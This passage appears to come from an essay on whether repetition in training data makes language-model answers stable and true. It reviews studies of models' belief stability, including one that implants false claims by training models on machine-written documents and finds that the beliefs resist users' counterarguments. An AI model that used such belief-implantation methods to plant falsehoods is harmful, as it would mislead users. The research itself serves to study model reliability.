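The case also depends on every website having copied one book. If fifty writers had each consulted the register, the model's answer would have been safer. A thousand copies of one book may well make the answer more stable, but they don't make it safer.

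### Repetition and truth

If repetition is what makes a model's answers stable, stable answers will tend to be true only to the extent that often-repeated claims are. Some researchers have tested this by repeating falsehoods. They have a language model write documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that take a false claim for granted, and then train another model on them. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), a Llama model that rated many such documents as obviously machine-written still changed its beliefs after training on them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares this method with simply stating the false claim in the prompt. When a user argued against the claim, models trained on 10,000 documents about it alone held on to it better than models that were given it in the prompt, so repetition can evidently make a falsehood quite stable.

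Training could still favour the truth when true and false claims are equally common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He compared the probability the model gave to the correct solution with the total it gave to all the wrong solutions his program could have generated. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50 percent.

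When the errors were random, the largest of the main set of models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59 percent, and the smaller ones showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one false rule, such as a consistent mistake in factoring, no model preferred the truth. The correct solution got between 43.5 and 48.8 percent, falling below 50 mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Models did prefer the truth to one other false rule, and Krestnikov can't explain why. These models are tiny by current standards and learned mathematics, not birth dates, so the results are only suggestive. They give little reason to think that training filters out a falsehood that is as common and as orderly as the truth.

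The same experiment helps explain why stable answers are still often true. Suppose half the texts that mention a singer's birthday give the right date, and the other half are spread evenly over ten wrong dates. A model that copied these frequencies would give the right date a probability of 50 percent and each wrong date 5 percent. With random sampling off, it would name the right date every time. Repetition is a fairly good sign of truth because correct reports of a fact agree with each other, while careless mistakes tend to differ. The exception is when many writers repeat the same mistake, as they do when they pass on a myth or copy one faulty book.

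Repetition can't fully explain stability, because chatbot training made models confident about obscure subjects that probably appeared rarely in their training data. Familiarity seems to matter in another way. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, asked 21 models whether simple statements were true, false or neither, and then asked again after listing 100 other claims as context. Some lists contained claims from fiction, such as that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others contained claims with made-up names that could not have been in any model's training data, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

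After claims with made-up names were added, the typical model withdrew 51 to 53 percent of the true statements about real cities' locations that it had accepted, compared with 27 percent after the fictional claims. Switching to "neither" counted as a withdrawal, so not every withdrawal was a new false belief. The experiment varied how familiar the added claims were but kept the tested facts the same, so it doesn't directly establish that familiar facts are more stable. An exploratory analysis provides a hint that they are, since in 15 of the 21 models the withdrawn statements included a recognisable group about rare or obscure things, such as nard, an aromatic plant.

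Someone who wants stability to be more than a trace of repetition might look for a more demanding kind. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, adapt one from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, on whose theory a belief is stable if it remains probable given anything else that the believer doesn't reject. They define the stability of a belief P as a share:

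Stability of P = (number of unrejected claims x for which the probability of P given x stays above the threshold for belief) ÷ (number of unrejected claims x)

Suppose a model assigns the same probability to "Oslo is in Norway" as to "Paris is in France", but also assigns some probability to Oslo being in Sweden. The belief about Oslo is then more fragile, though rewording may not reveal this. The researchers estimated these probabilities from the internal activity of 12 models on three subjects. When a user repeatedly challenged the models' beliefs, those with lower stability shifted more than equally probable ones with higher stability in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

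Unlike rewording, this measure tests whether a belief fits with the rest of what a model accepts. But a false belief can fit too. If a model also believes that Parliament House is in Sydney and that the prime minister works there, its belief that Sydney is the capital will fit well with its other beliefs. So will its belief that Brandt is still the mayor, since nothing it was trained on before March counts against that.
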